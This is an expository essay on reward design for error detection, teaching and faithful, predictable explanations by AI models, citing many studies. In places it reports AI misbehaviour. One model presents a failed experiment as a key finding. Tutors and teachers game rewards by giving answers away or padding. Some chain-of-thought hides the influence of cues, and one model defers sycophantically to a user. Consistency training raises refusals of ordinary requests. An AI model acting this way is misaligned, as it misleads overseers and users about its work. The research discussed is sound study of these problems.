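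*ProcessBench*, which Alibaba's Qwen team released later that year, tested whether models could locate natural errors. Experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one, in 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions, $a$, and on sound ones, $b$:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This measure is stricter than balanced accuracy, because a model that always answers "no error" scores zero instead of 50%. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9%.

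*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) suggests that learning to criticise can also help a model solve problems. Wang, Yue and Chen trained models to imitate GPT-4o's critiques of often flawed answers instead of imitating answers directly. These models scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher on mathematics tests than models trained to imitate answers. However, they learned by imitation, not from a reward for finding planted errors.

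Current models can expose errors that experts have missed. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The model's answers matched the corrected solutions.

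The model solved the problems independently rather than checking the experts' solutions. The experts noticed the disagreement and found the mistakes themselves. This is strong evidence that the model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it can locate an error in someone else's reasoning. The model also raised false alarms, rejecting two solvable problems as impossible when it didn't have web search.

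Errors in experts' solutions can end up in the answer key used for training, and a model that correctly flags them would then lose reward. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore separates real model errors from wrong marks caused by a grading program that fails to recognise a correct answer, or by a defective problem or reference solution.

A model can calculate well and still fail to notice that a problem is flawed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs flawed mechanics problems with valid versions of the same problems. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a flawed problem and correctly calculated the quantities that didn't depend on a figure stated in it. One case can't show how common this is, but a test made of such pairs can measure it, because a model has to solve the valid version and reject the flawed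 one.

### Errors in one's own work

Finding one's own mistakes is harder because the wrong idea that caused a mistake can also make it look right. Benny would have approved his own answer of 1.2 for 2/10 because it followed his rule for decimals.

Early attempts to have models correct themselves often failed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to grade-school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review, so it must have introduced more errors than it fixed. A later study, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), found that models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the same error when the researchers planted it in the model's own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures, so the models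 could apparently recognise the error but didn't check for it unprompted.

Much stronger models still miss some of their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI had models do tasks drawn from its staff's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The percentage was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that the interpretation was wrong.

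*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

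These results are a reason not to let a model supply the answer key for its own error-detection training. The potemkin study also found models rejecting examples they had written, so self-review can fail through inconsistency as well as bias. A developer also shouldn't simply reward a model for each error it corrects in its own drafts, because the model could increase its reward by adding easy errors.

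### Planted and natural errors

A model can learn to find planted errors without getting better at finding natural ones. Suppose a developer takes the correct solution to the disease problem and changes the 89 false alarms to 69, but leaves the total at 98 positive results. A proofreader who knows nothing about probability could catch the error because 9 + 69 isn't 98.

Natural errors usually carry through the rest of the work. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread across them. Other errors came from using something correct in the wrong place. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas that hold in five dimensions on a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant paper when the problem specified different data. A checker has to know what the problem requires to find such errors,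 because each line of the calculation may follow correctly from the one before.

A better way to plant an error is to start from a wrong idea and work the problem through consistently, as BUGGY did with faulty procedures and McLaren and colleagues did with misconceptions. The wrong ideas should come from real mistakes. Brown and Van Lehn describe how BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, analysed the work of thousands of students, which helped researchers build an extensive catalogue of subtraction errors. Developers could similarly collect wrong solutions from many models, though someone would still have to label them reliably.

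The flawed and sound solutions should also come from the same source. If a model writes the flawed ones and the sound ones come from a textbook, the checker can learn to recognise the writer instead of the errors. Having one model rewrite both, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would remove some of the stylistic clues to the source.

Patterns in the errors themselves are harder to remove. Many wrong solutions to the disease problem end with the detection rate, 90%, so a model could learn to flag any solution that does. To catch this, a developer can include a problem about a clinic where 90 of 190 patients are ill. The test is positive for 81 of the ill patients and nine of the 100 healthy ones, so the correct answer is 81/90, or 90%. The developer can also include a solution that reaches 9% only by copying the false-alarm rate.

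| Solution | Correct verdict | Flags any answer equal to the detection rate | Solves the problem and compares answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by the wrong group, gets 90% | Error | Error | Error |
| Counts correctly, gets 9% | No error | No error | No error |
| Counts correctly at the clinic, gets 90% | No error | Error | No error |
| Copies the false-alarm rate, gets 9% | Error | No error | No error |
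| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The pattern-matcher does no better than chance on these four solutions. A model that solves the problem itself does better but misses the copied answer because it doesn't check the reasoning. As with tests of transfer, a developer should keep some kinds of error out of training, such as a correct formula applied to the wrong kind of problem.

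## Teaching: rewarding an explanation by what a student can then do

Finding the mistake in someone's solution to the disease problem does them little good if they divide by the wrong group again next time. They need an explanation that changes what they do, and the plainest way to check for that is to give them another problem. A teaching reward does this with a student model, a second model that attempts problems both with and without the explanation. The explanation $e$ earns the improvement:

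$$R(e)=P(\text{right on fresh problems}\mid \text{student has read } e)-P(\text{right on fresh problems}\mid \text{no explanation})$$

Suppose a student model solves 40% of problems like the disease problem unaided and 70% after reading a good explanation. That explanation earns 30 points. A second explanation only states the answer, about 9%. After reading it, the student gets the original problem right 95% of the time but solves only 42% of new problems, in which the disease is more common or the test less accurate. The second explanation therefore earns 2 points. If the developer had scored the student on the original problem, it would have earned 55 points and probably beaten the good one.

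Nobody has to judge how the explanation reads, so numbered steps and technical terms raise the reward only as much as they help the student. But the reward is noisy. With ten fresh problems, the explanation that gives away the answer would do at least as well as the good one about one time in seven. To reliably tell an explanation that gets students to 70% correct from one that gets them to 67%, a developer would need roughly 1,900 problems for each.

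### What good teachers know

People can teach something without thinking about it. In work published in 2007 and 2008, the psychologists Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi examined students who tutored other students. Most untrained tutors summarised the source material and added little, which Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-telling. Tutors learned more when they checked their own understanding, drew inferences and went beyond the text, which Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-building. The other student's questions often prompted this, and a tutor's reply was more likely to contain an inference when the question contained one.

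A tutor can help a student by reciting a good textbook the student hasn't read, so a reward for one-way explanations would also reward recitation. That may be fair, since the student did learn something, but it makes the student's learning weaker evidence that the tutor understood the material. Letting the student model ask questions and scoring the whole conversation would make recitation less useful.

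Good teachers also know what their students are likely to get wrong. In 2013 Philip Sadler and colleagues reported a study of 181 teachers of middle-school physical science and 9,556 of their students. Teachers and students answered the same multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also picked the wrong answer they thought students would choose most often. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, classes improved much more if their teacher could identify it than if the teacher knew only the right answer. On the other questions, it was enough for the teacher to know the right answer. The researchers didn't assign teachers at random, so those who knew the popular mistakes may have been better in other ways. But a general difference in teaching skill should have shown up on both kinds of question.

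In the disease problem, a student who answers 90% needs to hear which group to divide by, while a student who copied the false-alarm rate needs to hear why that rate isn't the answer. The same explanation could earn 30 points with one student and almost none with the other. A developer would need student models with several different wrong ideas, preferably ones that people have, because a teacher model that trains only with model students will learn to correct the mistakes models make.

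Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested whether models work out what a learner is missing. In their task, a learner moves down through a network of points, each worth some reward, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the route the learner took, and may reveal one connection. The best choice is the one with the highest expected improvement:

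$$U(x)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid \text{route})\,\big[V(K\cup\{x\})-V(K)\big]$$

Here $K$ is a possible state of the learner's knowledge, $x$ is the connection the teacher reveals, and $V$ is the reward the learner can collect with that knowledge. This is the same teaching reward, but the teacher has to infer what the learner already knows from one piece of work. A simpler teacher could reveal a connection between two valuable points, but the learner may already know it.

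The formula matched most models' choices better than the lazy rule did, and most models scored close to the best possible. People were more divided, with one cluster of good teachers and another that relied on rules of thumb. The researchers then had teachers start by marking three connections the learner probably didn't know. In an earlier experiment, this step had improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted after the step was dropped. The models marked sensible connections, but they did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some did worse. Many of them had little room to improve. The learner was also an ideal planner who lacked only information, whereas Benny had a wrong rule for decimals that one more fact would not have removed.

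### Tutors that give the answer away

Developers have already built rewards for whole tutoring conversations. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a tutor model talks a student model through a problem, and the student then attempts it $K$ times. The first part of the tutor's reward is the share of attempts that reach the right answer $s$:

$$r_{\text{sol}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat s^{(k)}=s\big]$$

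The student attempts the same problem it has just discussed and can still see the conversation, so the easiest way for the tutor to score 1 is to tell it the answer. To prevent this, several language models grade the tutor's teaching, including whether it simply solved the problem for the student. A weight, $\lambda$, sets how much these grades count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the researchers expect many tutors to give answers away. If it is very large, only the grades matter, and the researchers think the student may solve fewer problems but really learn how to solve them.

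The reward doesn't measure that learning, though. The judges grade the teaching by reading it, so a tutor could learn to sound patient and Socratic without helping anyone. Using several judges makes it harder to exploit the quirks of one, but they may all prefer the same style. If the student were scored on new problems, the judges would have less to do, because an answer to the old problem would be almost useless. As in a test of transfer, the new problems would have to differ in more than their numbers.

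### Making the solution less surprising

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, found a way to score an explanation with less computation. Their teacher model sees a problem with its full solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. The student model then reads the problem and the explanation, but doesn't have to answer. The researchers calculate how probable the student finds each token of the known solution, and the teacher's reward rises with that probability. This gives every explanation a finely graded score, which is less noisy than a pass-or-fail result. The teacher can also learn from problems it could not have solved itself.

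The score for the solution is

$$r^{\text{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}_k \log \pi_s(s_k)+\alpha\,\min_k \log \pi_s(s_k)$$

where $\pi_s(s_k)$ is the probability the student gives to the $k$-th token of the solution. The second term adds a little weight to the token the student finds hardest to accept.

Giving the answer away would earn a high score here as well. If the explanation reads "the answer is about 9%", the student will find a solution ending in 9% very probable. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for steps that the student would not have expected. At each token of the explanation, they compare two sets of predictions for what comes next. One comes from the teacher, who has seen the solution, and the other from the student, who has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The difference, $D_j$, is a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when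 the two sets of predictions agree. If the teacher is practically certain of a token to which the student gives a 5% chance, it is about 3.0, and if the student gives that token a 90% chance, it is about 0.1. The penalty and the full reward are

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}_j D_j+\alpha\,\max_j D_j,\qquad r=r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

with $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

An explanation that opens with "about 9%" incurs a large penalty, because nothing in the problem leads the student to expect that number. The plain explanation gives the same figure only after showing that nine of the 98 people who test positive are ill, so by then the student expects it.

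The maximum term still penalizes a hard step when filler lowers the average. Suppose a 100-token explanation has one hard step with a divergence of 10 and zero divergence elsewhere, so the average is 0.1. If the teacher adds 100 tokens of easy filler, the average falls to 0.05 and the explanation scores better without teaching any more. The maximum stays at 10 however much filler the teacher adds.

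Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher model with seven billion parameters, then trained fresh student models of the same size on its explanations of about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They compared these students with others trained on tidied-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They also trained teachers with parts of the reward removed.

| Source of the lessons | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
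|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum terms | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Teacher without the penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |

The teacher without the penalty learned to copy out the solution as its explanation, and its students did worse than they would have with no lessons. Without the minimum and maximum terms, explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's and became repetitive. So a reward that depends only on a student model can still encourage padding, one of the markers that a teaching reward is supposed to leave unrewarded.

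The evidence for the lead over R1 is weaker than the evidence that removing the penalty does harm. The AIME competition has 30 questions and each student answered each one once, so 23.3% against 20.0% is a difference of one question. Most of the lead comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The small teacher also wasn't independent of R1, because it had been trained on some of R1's reasoning before its reward training began.

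The reward seems to track teaching quality. Before the reward training, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between rank and the student's later results was above 0.89. This is good evidence about explanations from a teacher that had not yet been trained on the reward. The results in the table are better evidence about explanations written after that training, since those students faced new problems without a teacher.

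A model trained to solve problems made a poor teacher. Cetin and colleagues trained the same starting model to solve problems in the usual way, with a verifiable reward, and used its raw solutions as lessons. After these lessons and some reward training of their own, students averaged 38.6%, no better than untaught students. Students of the teacher trained to explain averaged 50.5% after the same further training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the problem-solver had apparently not been trained on R1's reasoning first.

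The penalty also discourages the steps a stuck student needs to hear, which are ones it would not have thought of, such as sending the doctor's rays from several directions. A surprising step can still raise the teacher's total score if it makes the solution much more probable. But the penalty always favors steps that already seem natural to the student, and these can include wrong steps if the student has a wrong idea.

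### Finishing someone else's solution

*Beyond Correctness*, the work by Lee and colleagues that found ordinary verifiable rewards making a model's reasoning slightly less consistent, proposes a remedy that also uses a second model. The model in training solves a problem. The researchers cut its reasoning off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and give the beginning to a smaller model, which they call the receiver. If the receiver completes the solution and gets the right answer, the first model earns a transfer reward, $R_{\text{trans}}=1$. Otherwise $R_{\text{trans}}=0$. The total is

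$$R=a\,R_{\text{ans}}+t\,R_{\text{trans}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the first model's own answer is right and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards a readable format. In the main experiment $a=0.1$ and $t=1$. Leaving format aside, a model that gets the answer right but loses its reader earns 0.1, and one that starts well and then slips earns 1.

Here, unlike in Cetin and colleagues' method, the model has to solve the problem without seeing the solution. If it starts with a wrong idea, it will usually mislead the receiver too.

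| | Before training | Reward for right answers | With the transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, average accuracy | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MATH-500, most common of 64 answers | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K, average accuracy | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| AMC23, most common of 64 answers | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

The gains are modest but appear on every test. On MATH-500, the gain for the most common of 64 answers is 2.0 points. (The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives it as 3.6, which is the gain for 16 answers.) Running the receiver added about 7% overhead to each training step, but the model needed far fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. Late in ordinary training, the receiver became less able to finish the model's solutions even though the model's own accuracy held steady, so a receiver can reveal a decline that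 the usual score misses.

The result depends on which model is the receiver. The model in training and the usual receiver both belonged to the Qwen family. When Lee and colleagues used a Llama model of similar size as the receiver, average accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below the 76.2% from rewarding right answers alone. Perhaps the Llama model was worse at mathematics and gave a noisier signal, or perhaps the reward from Qwen receivers partly reflected a shared way of writing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a reward for reasoning that others can follow ought to use several kinds of receiver.

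The receiver also works on the original problem, never a new one, which corresponds to the student's 95% in the example at the start of this section, not its 42%. If the cut comes late enough, the text before it may already contain the answer.

### What the reader takes from it

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this kind of success comes from reading off the answer. They had three stronger models write out their reasoning on a set of problems, then showed it to four weaker models in growing portions, starting with none of it and adding a tenth at a time. At each stage, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning.

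With the complete reasoning, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones, and the gap on AIME problems averaged 0.17 percentage points. On its own, the weakest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only about 16% of those problems, while the three stronger models solved between 70% and 84%. It scored higher with the reasoning but had learned little competition mathematics.

When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first right answers came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text, so they were copying it. When they could keep reasoning, 88.1% of first right answers came before that point. An unfinished solution can therefore help a reader even before it states the answer. Lee and colleagues' receiver also continues the reasoning, which suggests that their method mostly rewards real help, at least on problems of this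 kind. A developer could make this more certain by always cutting the solution off before the answer first appears, which a program can check when the answer is a number.

Some of those early successes were problems the weaker model could have solved anyway. Cheng and colleagues excluded these and examined 494 beginnings that had turned a failure into a success before the answer appeared. In 235 of them, the useful content was an approach, such as a good way to set up the equations or split the problem into cases. In 234, it was concrete progress, such as an intermediate result. A language model sorted them, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so the even split is approximate. A teaching reward that scores the student on the original problem credits both kinds equally, even though an approach can help with the next problem and an intermediate result rarely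 can.

The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge. The weaker models differed from each other before they had read any of the reasoning. When they had to answer at once, 64.4% of their first right answers came before the text gave the answer, which means that much of their success came from their own abilities.

### Whose understanding is it?

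In Cetin and colleagues' method, the teacher model is given the solution and only has to write an explanation that leads to it. Suppose the teacher cannot solve the disease problem but is given the answer, about 9%. It could write that the test wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, so a positive result means about a 9% chance of disease. The student would then assign the solution a high probability. If the student tends to copy numbers from the question, it would also assign the faulty step a high probability, so the penalty would be small. This explanation is as wrong as the polished one, but its reward could still be high. Testing the student on a new problem with a different share of ill people would reveal the error.

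Cetin and colleagues would not see this as an objection, because they wanted good training material. They also point out that human teachers work from known solutions. A teacher who can fill in the missing steps of a proof has to understand something about them. But a developer who wants evidence that the teacher understands the subject would be safer withholding the solution, as Lee and colleagues do, or providing it and scoring the student only on new problems.

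A capable student can also make the reward unreliable, because it may notice a wrong step in an explanation, ignore it and solve the problem anyway. Lee and colleagues' reward would then score the flawed reasoning as sound. Subtracting the student's unaided score does not help under Group Relative Policy Optimization, because that score is the same for every explanation in a group and cancels out. If a student solves 40% of problems alone, and 35% or 30% after two bad explanations, the algorithm will reinforce the one that leads to 35%, even though it made the student worse. A developer can avoid this by skipping any group in which no explanation raises the student's score above its unaided level.

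A useful student already solves some of the problems, but not nearly all of them. One that solves 95% can improve by at most five percentage points, and one that solves none may be beyond help. Developers pick training problems that a model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and that range is a sensible guide here too. Using several students also helps, because an error in the explanation that one student corrects may mislead another.

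The reward also misses understanding that isn't expressed in words, such as the mechanic's understanding of engines. A low teaching reward is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand, and developers should consider it alongside the model's own results on unfamiliar problems.

### A human student and a referee

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed teaching as a test of AI in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), before any of these rewards existed. In their test, a teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart across a range of non-trivial cases, Krenn and colleagues say that the teacher has understood the theory, reasoning that teachers can pass on only the understanding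 they have.

Comparing the student with the teacher is an odd choice because, as Barman and colleagues noted, both can be equally wrong. They would be if the teacher passed on the polished explanation. A good teacher would also fail if an exceptional student worked out more than she had been told, because the referee could then tell the two apart. Scoring the student against outcomes, such as how many of a hospital's patients who test positive turn out to be ill, would avoid both problems.

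The test's great advantage is that it uses human students, since people are usually the ones who need the explanation. But this also makes it far too slow for training. Cetin and colleagues scored about 128,000 explanations in a short training run. At five minutes each, human students would have needed more than 10,000 hours just to read them. A developer could train with student models and occasionally test a small sample of explanations on people. If the explanations that help the models most aren't also the ones that help people most, the developer is using the wrong student models.

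### Solved problems that nobody has learned from

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The statement came a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now settle important questions, but they object to AI companies using such questions as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

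The medallists' reasons are largely about teaching. *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！* (刘, 2026), a fuller account of their statement, explains that solving a famous problem used to produce a new method or concept. Mathematicians then lectured on it, argued about it and simplified it until graduate students, and eventually undergraduates, could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will leave no time for this. They add that mathematicians set problems for students largely to develop the abilities that research requires, which is also the best reason for a tutor not to give students the answer.

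A computer-checked proof is about as good as a verifiable reward can get, but the check establishes only that the theorem is true. Someone who reads the proof may still be unable to use its main idea on another problem. A developer could reward teaching that ability separately, by having a model write an exposition of the proof, giving it to students, and testing them on related problems that the same idea solves.

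Using models as students would make this affordable, but the medallists care about understanding among people, and the experiments by Cetin, Lee and Cheng and their colleagues all used models as readers. A harder problem is how long an idea can take to prove useful. The medallists point out that some ideas took decades or even centuries to become widely used tools, and a test given an hour after reading can't show whether an idea will become one.

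## Rewarding explanations that let others predict a model's behaviour

A teaching reward scores an explanation by how well a student model then solves new problems. A developer can instead have the second model predict what the explaining model will answer, right or wrong, and reward the explanation when it makes those predictions more accurate. This matters to anyone deciding when to rely on a model, because an explanation that gives them the wrong idea of how the model works will lead them to trust it when they shouldn't.

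### Precision and generality

Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured a version in which a reader sees a question with a model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answers to altered versions of the question.

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes for sparrows, penguins and ostriches too. If it answers yes only for sparrows, one of the three predictions is correct, so the explanation's precision is 1/3. A question about bats wouldn't count, because the explanation implies nothing about bats.

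Generality measures how varied the questions are that the explanation covers. Let $C$ be the altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x)$ the reader's prediction for question $x$, $o(x)$ the model's actual answer, and $\alpha(x,x')$ the similarity of two questions. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbb{1}[h(x)=o(x)],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\operatorname{avg}_{x\neq x'}\,\alpha(x,x')$$

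One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words. "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word of three, a similarity of 0.33, so the explanation about all birds has a generality of 0.67. An explanation about eagles alone would lead to questions such as "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?", which share two words of four, for a generality of 0.5. Chen and colleagues report both precision and generality because a narrow explanation like this one could easily be perfectly precise.

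On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then said it wasn't hard to find pork belly there. The correlation between precision and how plausible people found an explanation was only about 0.02. Those models are old, but the weak correlation is a reason to doubt that preference rewards will produce explanations that help people predict a model.

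### Subtracting what the reader could guess

Readers can often predict a model's answers without any explanation. Someone who knows only that it said yes about eagles will guess that it says yes about sparrows. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well their readers could guess without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had readers predict each answer both without and with the explanation. If $A$ is the reader's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

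$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% gains 5 of a possible 20 points, so its NSG is 25%. A negative score means the explanation misled the reader.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most of the altered questions came from real records that differed from the original in one or two details. Every model's explanations helped five readers, which were also language models, predict its answers to the altered questions, with gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In a dilemma where a car would kill four men by going straight or four women by swerving, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. It contradicted that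 principle by choosing to swerve when the men and women changed places.

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model's answers to the same question vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that single runs are poor evidence about whether an explanation is accurate. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect reader could reach a gain of 77.8%, while the measured gain was 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the measured gain and 100%.

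### Faithful but wrong

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, as the disease problem shows. In this table, the reader sees a model's answer for a disease that affects 1% of people, then predicts its answer for one that affects 10%.

| How the model gets its answer | Its answer at 1% | Its explanation | Reader's prediction at 10% | Its answer at 10% |
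|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the positive results | 9% (right) | Counts the positive results | 53% | 53% |
| Copies the false-alarm rate | 9% (right) | Counts the positive results | 53% | 9% |
| Copies the detection rate | 90% (wrong) | The test is 90% sensitive | 90% | 90% |

The model in the middle row gives a correct answer and a correct explanation, but the explanation is unfaithful and the reader's prediction is wrong. The model in the bottom row is wrong both times, but it would still receive the full reward for predictability.

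Predictability is also an imperfect sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of all a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no human reader could use it to predict the model's behaviour.

### Training on the reader's predictions

Hase and Potts (2026) turned this measure into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They applied it to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and altered the questions in two ways.

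One set-up adds a cue to a two-option question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. The altered question is the same question without the cue, so the reader has to work out whether the cue changed the answer. On MMLU questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time.

In the other set-up, a language model writes related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts keep the questions that the model and the reader answer differently. The reader then can't predict the model's answer just by solving the problem, and has to rely on the model's reasoning.

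Each round of training starts with the reader, another language model, predicting the answer to the altered question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If no sample of the reasoning is faithful, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, in the cue set-up by stating openly that the cue had an influence. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the reader predicts correctly. Training then makes faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely by minimising, in simplified form,

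$$L=-R\log p(r^{+},y^{+}\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\big(1-p(r^{-},y^{-}\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r^{+}$ is faithful reasoning and $y^{+}$ is the answer that follows it, while $r^{-}$ and $y^{-}$ are the unfaithful versions. The weight $R$ depends on how a reader's prediction after seeing the reasoning compares with that of a reader who sees only the answer. It is 5 when the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one or a right one into a wrong one.

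This weighting can also teach the model to follow cues, because it favours examples in which a cue changed the answer. A reader who sees only the answer rarely suspects a cue and so usually predicts wrongly on those examples, which is why they get the extra weight. Hase and Potts report that a weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models and that a higher weight could raise it. A developer who rewards a model for admitting an influence therefore has to check that training isn't strengthening that influence.

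Plain accuracy would be misleading here, as in error detection, because the cues reserved for testing changed only 16% of answers. Hase and Potts instead score the reader by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of cue-driven answers that it catches and the share of other answers that it correctly judges not to be cue-driven. A reader who never suspects a cue therefore scores zero, because its first rate is zero.

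Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the reader caught 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement also appeared on cues and question sets outside the training data, and the model's own accuracy usually changed by only a point or two.

One question came from someone who had eaten her husband's last doughnut, with a note that the user thought this was not wrong. Before training, the model agreed without saying that the user's opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and gave the same answer. Its explanation had become more faithful, but it still deferred to the user.

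The results were much weaker for the related questions, where the reader's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four question sets, the reader improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. On MMLU, the reader didn't improve.

Training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option. In another variation, Hase and Potts put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help when it guessed wrong. They suggest that this may also explain the weak results on related questions, since a model can't easily explain how it would respond to a change it can't anticipate.

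### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

A model can become more predictable by explaining itself better or by behaving more simply. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write rules describing which requests it refuses. Another model then used the rules to write requests that Llama ought to refuse, but Llama refused only 36% of them. After training that changed the rules to fit the behaviour, Llama refused 92%.

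Training the behaviour to fit the rules instead cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%. With a simple reward for consistency, the model often drifted towards the rule "be safe", which is too vague to predict anything. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues had to demand specific rules and use a panel of judges with conflicting ethical views, who would tend to disagree about how to apply a vague rule.

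They also warn that such training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. In the disease problem, a model could make itself perfectly predictable by always answering 90%.

### Explanations that mislead strong readers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that models show without planted cues. An AI investigator reads a model's responses to many prompts, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, a function called randomNum(max, min) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model got it wrong in one of 30, so the original names apparently caused the error.

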